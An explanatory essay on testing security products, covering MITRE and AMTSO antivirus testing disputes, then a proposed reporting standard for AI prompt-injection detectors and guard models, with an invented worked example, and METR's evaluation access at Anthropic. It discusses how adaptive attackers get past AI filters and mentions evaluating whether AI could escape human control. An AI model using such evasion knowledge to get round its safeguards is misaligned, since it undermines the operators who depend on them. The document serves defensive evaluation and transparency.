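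The footnote matters because MITRE let vendors retest. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* says that in 2024 vendors had a day after the detection rounds to change settings, add detection rules and try again. A second-run result is useful because it shows what a product can do once its vendor has seen what it missed, but a customer under attack gets no second run. The figure also depends on what counts as a detection. Sophos's alerts named the technique in 86 of the 90 steps, so its score would be 96% by Cynet's stricter measure.

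Vendors were already counting results differently in 2023. According to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025), Palo Alto Networks was the only vendor to claim a perfect score that year, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft reported 100% coverage by counting any detection, including activity their products had logged without raising an alert.

It isn't clear that buyers should want 100% detection. Forrester points out that ordinary users perform some of the steps every day, such as opening a command shell. A product that raises an alert each time will overwhelm its operators with false alarms. Some vendors' products had issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario, so in 2024 MITRE began to add harmless background activity and report the number of alerts. Forrester also suspects that vendors claiming 100% have switched on settings that no real company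 could tolerate, or have shown only the results that suit them.

Vendors began to leave as MITRE made the test harder. The table uses Techzine's figures, which include 29 participants for 2023. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) gives 30 for that year.

| Year | Participants | Detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | average 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | average 73% |
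| 2024 | 19 | below 50% for two-thirds of participants |
| 2025 | 11 | average almost 100% |

The departure of weaker vendors, which Techzine gives as the reason for the jump in 2025, cannot fully explain it. Such departures are selection of the kind in the worked example, except that vendors dropped out before the test instead of hiding results after it. Only six or seven vendors can have scored above 50% in 2024. Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, which both claimed 100% that year, then left, so at most five of the high scorers can have returned. At least six of the 11 participants in 2025 had therefore either scored below 50% the year before or, like CrowdStrike, not taken part. They may have prepared better, or the new test may have been easier for them. MITRE warns against comparing years, because it imitates different attackers each time.

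Three large vendors withdrew from the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations in 2025. Microsoft announced its decision in June, saying it wanted to focus on its internal security programme and new products (Selvaraj, 2025, *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*). SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. SentinelOne (2025) praised the evaluations but gave much the same reason for leaving. Palo Alto Networks repeated in its withdrawal statement that its product had achieved 100% in the previous two rounds.

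MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, gave further explanations in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025): taking part demands a lot of staff time, MITRE may have made the test too hard, and a yearly forum for vendors had lapsed. An engineering director at CrowdStrike called the evaluations "vendor theater", although CrowdStrike took part that year and advertised its perfect score. A vendor that has scored 100% also has a motive to stay away that nobody mentioned, since it can only match that result or do worse, and it can keep quoting the old figure if it doesn't take part.

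A voluntary test has to keep attracting vendors even though the results might embarrass them. MITRE (2025) promised more dialogue with vendors for the 2026 round, and in February 2026 it set up an advisory council. These changes could make the test more realistic, since vendors know where an artificial set-up distorts the results. They could also make the test easier on the vendors, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which had happened.

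SE Labs announced a new test, PIVOT, in September 2026, and Poireault reports that Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have confirmed they are taking part. SE Labs imitates known attackers from start to finish and plans to publish the results in January 2027, after analysts at Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence. Because these five vendors have made their participation public, readers will notice if one is missing from the results. Vendors that joined without saying so could still drop out unnoticed.

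### The NSS Labs lawsuits

NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, ran a private test of Falcon for its maker, CrowdStrike, which considered the work badly flawed. NSS then tested Falcon for a public comparison. In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop publication, arguing that the test was incomplete and that NSS had obtained the software improperly, in breach of its licence terms. The judge refused, and NSS released the report that week.

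The companies settled in May 2019. NSS withdrew its results for Falcon and acknowledged that they were inaccurate, because its testing was incomplete and it had not turned on the product's prevention features. This supports CrowdStrike's complaint about quality, although NSS made the admission as part of a settlement and no outside expert had ruled on it. The court's refusal to block publication left an inaccurate result in circulation for two years, but an order blocking it would have given every vendor with a bad score a reason to sue.

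There were other disputes about tests at the time, including the one over Cylance's malware samples. AMTSO's members approved a draft testing standard in May 2017, and Jacob (2017), in *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*, presents it as a response to "several recent controversies". In September 2018 NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET in a federal court in California under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. NSS alleged that the vendors had conspired to prevent independent tests through restrictive licence terms and by agreeing to boycott laboratories that did not follow AMTSO's standard. The defendants denied the accusation.

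In August 2019 the judge dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS to amend it. NSS dropped the case later that year, so no court decided whether the vendors had conspired. The laboratory closed in October 2020 and blamed the effects of the pandemic.

### The AMTSO standard, step by step

AMTSO now checks tests against version 1.3 of its standard, which it applied to SE Labs' autumn 2026 tests. AMTSO's short guide describes the same sequence of steps as version 1.2, from 2019. The full text of version 1.2 sets out the duties of each side.

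A laboratory first writes a test plan, following the outline in AMTSO's *Test Plan Template and Usage Directions* (2020). The plan must cover the purpose of the test, the products and their settings, the source of the samples and the scoring. It must also explain what evidence vendors will receive and whether they can dispute results. Because the laboratory commits to the plan before it has results, it cannot quietly change the scoring afterwards to suit a customer.

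Next, the laboratory notifies vendors. Version 1.2 of the standard requires it to do so at least five business days before the test starts, and AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days. Posting the plan on AMTSO's website is enough, even if a vendor doesn't read it. So even if SE Labs never contacted TotalAV, as TotalAV complained, SE Labs may not have breached the standard.

The dates in two of the 2026 listings are harder to reconcile with the rule. SE Labs issued its notice on 13 July for a test that had begun on 6 July, though AMTSO confirmed that SE Labs had complied. MRG Effitas gave at most three business days' notice, on 20 May for a test that began on 26 May. Version 1.3 may have relaxed the requirement, or an earlier notice may have covered these tests as part of a series.

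Each vendor then decides whether to become a participant. Laboratories may charge a fee for entering a test, but they may not charge extra for participant status. Participants must disclose conflicts of interest and any difference between the tested product and the one on sale, which was the issue in the Qihoo case. They must also disclose any feature that prevents accurate testing or treats files differently because of names that testers are known to use. The rule on names would have covered Tencent's list of test programs. The disclosures rely on the vendor's signed statement, and a vendor that prefers not to make them can remain "included".

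Vendors may not alter a product during the test to influence the result, though ordinary updates are allowed. The laboratory must treat all products equally, whoever ordered the test. If a product's detection rate falls from 90% to 0% in a month, for instance, the laboratory must contact the vendor before concluding that the product is at fault.

After the test, an optional dispute process lets vendors examine the evidence and challenge mistakes. The standard allows laboratories to offer this only to participants or only to paying clients. Suppose two products each miss ten of 500 samples, with no overlap, and four of each product's misses are on broken files. If only the first vendor pays to dispute its results, the laboratory removes that vendor's four broken files and leaves the other four in the test. The first product then scores 98.8% and the second 98.0%, although they are equally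 good. Version 1.2 requires the laboratory to mark such differences in treatment in its tables, but not to correct the scores.

Vendors can also comment publicly, once on the plan and once on the results, and the laboratory may reply once to each comment. Participants may discuss how their product performed, but under version 1.2, included vendors may only explain why they did not become participants.

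Finally, AMTSO reviews the documents and publishes a compliance report. For example, in its report on an MRG Effitas test, AMTSO (2018) waived one departure from the standard, noted two slips (a wrong term for participants and a missing link to the test plan) and confirmed the test as compliant. The points listed in the report's conclusion don't cover whether the attacks were realistic or the scores correct.

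### What compliance leaves open

AMTSO's standard is meant to make tests fair and transparent, but version 1.2 states that it does not assure the accuracy of the results. Confirmation is not an endorsement of the test or of any product in it. The laboratory must, however, disclose how it funded the test, which other services it sells to vendors, and whether a sponsor supplied or selected any of the samples.

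The standard is weakest on unpublished results. AMTSO confirms only public tests. If a laboratory submits a test and never publishes it, AMTSO removes the notice and the test plan from its website. Unlike medical trial registers, the website therefore keeps no record of tests that laboratories planned and then abandoned.

Critics, including NSS Labs, have argued that vendors dominate AMTSO and can bend the rules in their own favour. The list of people who worked on version 1.2 partly supports this. Ten of the 15 worked for security vendors, including two for Microsoft, and only two worked for testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs. AMTSO replies that its board includes people from both testers and vendors, "ensuring that power cannot be abused".

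A mixed board guarantees little if one side has most of the votes, so the rules are better evidence, and they don't all favour vendors. A laboratory may test a product against its maker's wishes, and its test can comply even if no vendor agrees to participate. AMTSO also promises to defend compliant tests in public and to support testers' access to products. But paid disputes and the removal of abandoned tests suit vendors that can afford the fees or want a result to disappear. Laboratories benefit too, because they earn money from the disputes and avoid awkward questions when abandoned tests are removed. The interests that vendors and laboratories share may therefore be a more serious problem than vendor dominance, since buyers, who would benefit most from a record of missing results, had no obvious representative among the 15.

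In an AMTSO brochure, a manager at McAfee writes that there is now "much more of a partnership" between vendors and testers. This partnership has probably reduced the number of lawsuits and misconfigured products, but buyers might still prefer testers to be more independent of vendors.

### A test framework for AI guardrails

The same question now arises for prompt-injection detectors. In March 2026, an organisation that uses the NSS Labs name and claims the old laboratory's legacy published a white paper on testing AI guardrails, with support from F5, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026), the white paper argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic tests with hostile prompts. It recommends testing how well guardrails detect threats in a model's input, control what its output contains and restrain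 AI agents. It also calls for independent validation based on real-world use.

All three supporters sell guardrails that such a test would cover. Their engineers know how these products fail, and a test that ignored this knowledge would probably be worse. But the supporters also have a say in what the test counts as a failure. In the blog post *Setting the standard*, Lauth, F5's marketing director for AI, hopes that buyers who understand rigorous testing will push the rest of the industry forward. The main recommendations that Knowles lists leave out false alarms, so a test that covered only those recommendations could give its highest score to a detector that blocks everything.

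NSS Labs has also drafted a methodology for testing AI protection products and invited vendors and the businesses that buy from them to comment by 15 May 2026. If it publishes the comments and the changes it made in response, outsiders will be able to see whose objections led to changes in the test.

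## Evaluation rules for AI safety filters

Developers use several kinds of filter on a language model's inputs and outputs. Prompt-injection detectors look for planted instructions. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, are language models that label prompts or answers as safe or harmful. Misuse classifiers block requests and answers that could help someone cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack. Governments and researchers have proposed rules for evaluating AI systems, and some of these suit filters well, but the rules give less guidance on which figures a filter's maker should publish.

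### What official guidance covers

The guidance closest to this subject is *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in 2025 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models. It gives developers five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse.

A developer first turns its policy into a testable requirement. For example, a rule against malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out, ideally with a description of the attackers the developer has in mind. The developer then lists its safeguards, including those that keep dangerous users out and those that keep the filters effective over time. Next it gathers evidence, which may come from people hired to attack the system, tests on existing datasets or automated attacks. An outside party should either gather this evidence or assess it. Because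 new attacks keep appearing, the developer also plans regular retests. Finally, it explains why the evidence is sufficient. AISI sees value in showing this explanation to outsiders and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

The first step helps buyers most, because it defines success before anyone sees a result. But the developer still sets the requirement and decides whether its safeguards meet it. The five steps also don't mention false alarms, so a filter that blocked every request would satisfy the requirement about cyberattacks. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI's follow-up, gives an example safety case, a structured argument that safeguards are good enough for a particular use.

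In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The practices are voluntary and suit the part of a filter test that uses a fixed set of items.

NIST's AI 800-3 deals with uncertainty in benchmark scores, using generalised linear mixed models. In the simplest form of such a model, applied to filters, the probability p that filter i classifies item j correctly depends on how good the filter is (a) and how easy the item is (b):

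log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a_i + b_j

The statistical model treats the test items as a sample from a larger population, so its intervals describe performance across that population. A tester could add a term for each family of attacks, because variants of one attack tend to succeed or fail together. NIST demonstrated the method with 22 language models on three general benchmarks, none of which tests a filter.

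An international network of government AI institutes published its own best practices in July 2026. NAAIMES (2026) leaves out three topics on which a filter's buyer would need guidance: "adversarial probing", automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the interpretation of results. More guidance may follow. The UK government announced in a written answer of 3 December, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that AISI would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

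The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a public body, has already run a large comparison of guard models. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) combines 40 safety datasets, adds prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish, and comes with software that runs the whole test. A general-purpose language model did about as well as specialised guard models of similar size, a result that a vendor of guard models would have had little reason to publish. However, developers can train on GuardBench's public data, and its attacks do not adapt to the filter.

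### Auditors, legal protection and binding rules

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three ways to help outsiders report flaws in AI systems: standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for testers, disclosure programmes in which companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, and a shared system for sending a report to everyone it affects. The legal promise matters for filters because trying to get past one can breach the vendor's terms of use. But it would not have given Palit and Woods access to the products they could not test, because a vendor that promises not to sue can still refuse to open an account. A flaw report also shows only that an attack exists, so buyers need a separate test to learn how often attacks succeed.

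*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors use private information to check developers' safety claims. The levels of assurance would range from a short audit of one system to continuous verification. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

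Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about this that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Filters are much easier to audit, because an auditor can check a claim that a filter catches 97% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, provided the claim specifies the attacks, the benign items and the threshold.

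The binding rules most relevant to filter evaluation apply to developers of large models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The European Commission can enforce this duty from August 2026. A California law in effect since 1 January 2026 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Neither law sets a minimum detection rate for filters or specifies how to report detection rates. Both laws would normally leave out a company that sells only a prompt-injection detector.

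### A candidate reporting standard

Vendors and testers could prevent most of the misleading comparisons seen in all four markets by publishing nine pieces of information with every detection rate.

The first rule is to record the provenance of the test data, including who wrote the attacks and the benign items, when, in what format, and whether the filter's maker saw any of them before the test. This guards against the advantage a vendor gets from writing its own test. The tester should also count the distinct families of attacks, because the confidence intervals depend on that number.

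An overlap audit helps keep a filter from getting credit for memorised answers. The maker searches its training data for the test items, then reports the share it found and the filter's detection rate on the remaining items. The tester can check how much the search misses by planting paraphrased test items in a copy of the training files and counting how many the search finds.

A filter should be tested at a single threshold, chosen on separate data before the test and used for every dataset. The maker should then publish both the detection rate and the false positive rate at that threshold. This prevents the maker from picking the best threshold for each dataset, or from advertising the detection rate of one setting beside the false positive rate of another, as Check Point did for its web application firewall.

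Testers need to measure false positives on benign items from sources that the maker did not use in development, because Shire and Kim found that a detector that rarely flags its maker's own benign prompts can still flag many from other sources. Testers should report separate rates for ordinary traffic and deliberately difficult prompts, because an average of the two depends mostly on how many of each they included.

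Intervals guard against treating luck as quality. The Wilson interval assumes independent items, so a test with related attacks needs a correction. If each family has m variants and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, n attacks carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The tester puts this smaller number into the Wilson formula.

The version entry identifies the product, its settings, the type of account and the dates of the test, so that nobody attributes an old result to a new product. For a cloud service, the tester can run the same few hundred prompts on the first and last days to check whether the vendor changed the filter in between.

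The attacker budget lists the number of attempts, the time and the knowledge the attacker had, and the attacker's success rate after different numbers of attempts. Readers need this information so that they don't mistake a high detection rate from a static test for protection against persistent attackers. If the filter's maker ran no adaptive test, the entry should make that clear.

The last two items are funding and publication. The funding entry covers payments for the test and any other business between the tester and the vendor, so readers can judge the incentives. Agreeing on publication in advance helps prevent vendors from inflating published scores by releasing only the good ones. Before the test starts, the parties enter it in a public register with a date by which the result will appear. If they abandon the test, the entry stays in the register with the reason. AMTSO's antivirus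 standard, by contrast, allows notices of unpublished tests to disappear.

Reporting everything on the list would burden a student who releases a free detector. But the version, threshold, intervals and funding take almost no effort to report. Getting benign data from an outside source takes more work, and an adaptive test can be expensive. A small maker could write "not done" for those two items, and the report would still give a buyer more information than a single percentage would.

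### An example with invented numbers

The product, laboratory and numbers in this example are invented. The vendor of Filter X, a prompt-injection detector, advertises a 99% detection rate, measured by cross-validation on its own data. It then commissions a test from a laboratory that follows the standard.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data provenance | 1,000 attacks, ten variants in each of 100 families, written by the laboratory in September 2026; the vendor had not seen them |
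| Operating point | Threshold of 0.80, fixed on separate data; caught 820 attacks (82%) |
| False positives on outside data | 90 of 10,000 ordinary messages (0.9%); 60 of 500 harmless messages about attacks (12%) |
| 95% intervals | Detection rate 77% to 86%; false positive rates 0.7% to 1.1% and 9% to 15% |
| Overlap audit | 60 test attacks found in the training data; the search found 35 of 50 planted paraphrases |
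| Attacker budget | 40 goals, up to 100 attempts at each, attacker told only "blocked" or "passed"; reached 6 goals after one attempt, 19 after ten and 31 after 100 |
| Version tested | Filter X 3.2, cloud service at default settings, ordinary customer account, 5 to 16 October; 200 repeated prompts scored the same on both dates |
| Funding | Vendor paid a fixed $40,000 in advance; no other business between them |
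| Publication | Registered on 1 September, due by 30 November whatever the result; vendor may comment but not edit |

The advertised 99% detection rate and the laboratory's 82% come from different attacks, so both could be accurate. A buyer who faces attacks like the laboratory's should expect the filter to miss about 18 in 100, rather than the 1 in 100 that the advertised rate implies.

The interval assumes a correlation of 0.3 between results for attacks in the same family. The 1,000 attacks therefore carry as much information as about 270 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). Without this correction, the interval would be about half as wide, running from 79% to 84%.

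The overlap matters little. The search found 70% of the planted paraphrases and 60 overlapping attacks, so the true overlap is probably about 86. Even if Filter X caught all 86 only because it had seen them in training, it caught 734 of the other 914, or 80.3%.

False alarms are a bigger concern. About 8% of the filter's alarms on ordinary traffic will be real if one message in 1,000 is an attack, and 48% if one in 100 is. A company whose staff often discuss security would have more false alarms than these figures imply, because the filter flagged 12% of harmless messages about attacks.

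The adaptive test might change a company's decision about buying the filter. A filter that stops 82% of attacks may be worth having against people who send the same text to everyone. But it failed on 31 of 40 goals against someone who could try 100 times, so a company that expects such attackers should not rely on it alone. The vendor could still fairly advertise "82% of new attacks stopped, 0.9% of ordinary messages blocked".

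### METR's access to Anthropic

A standard only works if outsiders can get the information it requires. The best-documented recent case of a developer giving outsiders access on its own terms is about the pace of research, not a filter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own work. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models.

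*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), an unsigned summary, reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half employees and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

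Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, unlike readers of an antivirus table from which a product was removed without notice.

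METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's report still gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that METR, working from the private version of the same report, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

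METR's other reviews suggest that it still criticises companies that give it access. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, whereas METR (2025) judged the redactions in a previous report justified on balance. However, outsiders cannot tell whether METR held back any criticism. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

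Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can fully check the main estimate. Anthropic refused a request for the unredacted report from the chair of a House of Commons committee. Replying for the company on 4 December, White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

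The chair, Byrne (2026), answered in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may justify keeping material from the public but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. This answers White's reason well, since rivals would learn nothing from a copy that stayed secret, although each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that the US Congress should see the full version.

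Anthropic also dropped one planned check before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models' capabilities. Bot Mutiny lists this change among METR's own disclosures. A public register would have recorded such a change even if the evaluator had no right to disclose it.

Filter tests need far less secrecy, because knowing a filter's detection rate, false positive rate and number of attempts would hardly help a rival train a better model. The contract for a filter test could therefore let the developer redact attack texts and model details, but none of the nine items.

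### Private or public test data

Publishing a test's data lets anyone check the test, but it also lets developers train on the items. The UK institute decided early on to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation (techUK, 2024). NIST has a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

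Private test data requires trust in whoever holds it. A government laboratory with no product on the market is easier to trust than Lakera, which sells a detector and owns the private PINT benchmark. The data is also hard to keep secret when the filter is a cloud service, because the tester has to send every item to the vendor's servers. The vendor can promise to delete the items, but the tester cannot confirm that it did. A private set may therefore be good for only one test of each cloud product, whereas a tester can run a downloadable detector offline as often as necessary.

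A sensible compromise is to keep the test items private during a round and publish them afterwards. Before the round, the laboratory can publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing the items. This is a short code computed from the file, and it would change if anyone altered a single item. Readers can later check the published items against the hash to verify that the laboratory did not drop any attacks after seeing the results.

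### Vendor comment or independence

Vendors know their products and can spot a tester's mistakes. NSS Labs published a result for CrowdStrike's Falcon without turning on its prevention features, an error the vendor could have identified in minutes. Anthropic's feedback on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) led to small changes in wording and improved part of the methodology, but the reviewers' conclusions stayed the same. Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review.

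A developer's veto can influence a review even if it is never used, because the reviewers know about it while they write. Editing rights have a different drawback, which is that readers cannot tell which wording came from the evaluator and which from the company. For example, METR (2026) states that it drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, that Anthropic reviewed and could edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. METR deserves credit for disclosing this. A separate published comment gives a vendor the same chance to correct mistakes and keeps its wording separate from the evaluator's.

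Vendors also tend to comment only on the attacks their filters missed, a known problem in antivirus testing. To correct for this, a tester could have a second person check a random sample of missed and caught attacks without seeing the filter's verdicts, and could publish a list of every item removed.

### Disclosure or security

Publishing the attacks that got past a filter lets other researchers verify the result and other vendors fix the same weakness, but it also gives attackers working examples. Software security researchers usually tell the vendor first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw. The disclosure programmes that Longpre and colleagues propose would bring that practice to AI. This approach suits prompt-injection detectors, which vendors can often update quickly. But some attacks on misuse classifiers might stay dangerous for years because the answers they draw out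 are themselves harmful, so keeping them secret indefinitely is easier to justify.

Limiting attack texts to a few testers has risks too, because each tester becomes a target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and that others probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. If METR had held a list of working attacks on a dozen filters, a successful break-in could have been serious. A tester can reduce this risk by deleting attack texts once the vendor has them, but this makes the test harder to audit.

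Neither concern justifies withholding the rates. A customer who doesn't know that a filter fails against persistent attackers may give an AI agent access it shouldn't have. Attackers can measure the failure rate themselves.

### Government, nonprofit or paid laboratories

The case for government testers is strongest where a test needs secret knowledge. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government argued that only governments can evaluate national security issues, because the work requires very sensitive information. This argument is persuasive for a misuse classifier meant to block help with weapons, but much less so for prompt-injection detectors, which university researchers have tested with public data and small budgets.

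Governments still need developers' cooperation to test models unless a law gives them access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute in September. By December, the government had told Parliament that it had a strong relationship with Anthropic and that testing of the most capable models before release was continuing. Both accounts can be true, because a developer that takes part voluntarily can skip one model and submit the next. A filter on public sale is easier to test, since a laboratory can buy an account if the vendor's terms allow it.

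A nonprofit such as METR can avoid fees from the companies it evaluates, but it still needs access, and the more access it has, the more it can lose by offending them. It also needs staff who understand the technology, and the same companies want to hire such people. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, according to Bot Mutiny. Abdullahi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's employee-like access inside the company also prompted questions about independent oversight.

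Paid laboratories can test many products every year. SecureIQLab considered 18 vendors for its test of AI security products, more than were covered in any of the academic comparisons of commercial filters. The weakness of paid laboratories is that a vendor can hire a different one after a bad result.

Evidence from another industry suggests that changing who hires the tester can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully,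 and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Filter vendors could pay into a similar fund, and an outside body could assign the laboratory and repeat part of each test. Pollution auditors measured a physical quantity against a legal limit, but a filter tester also has to choose which attacks to use. Assigning laboratories at random would weaken their incentive to choose easy attacks, but buyers would still need to know where the attacks came from.
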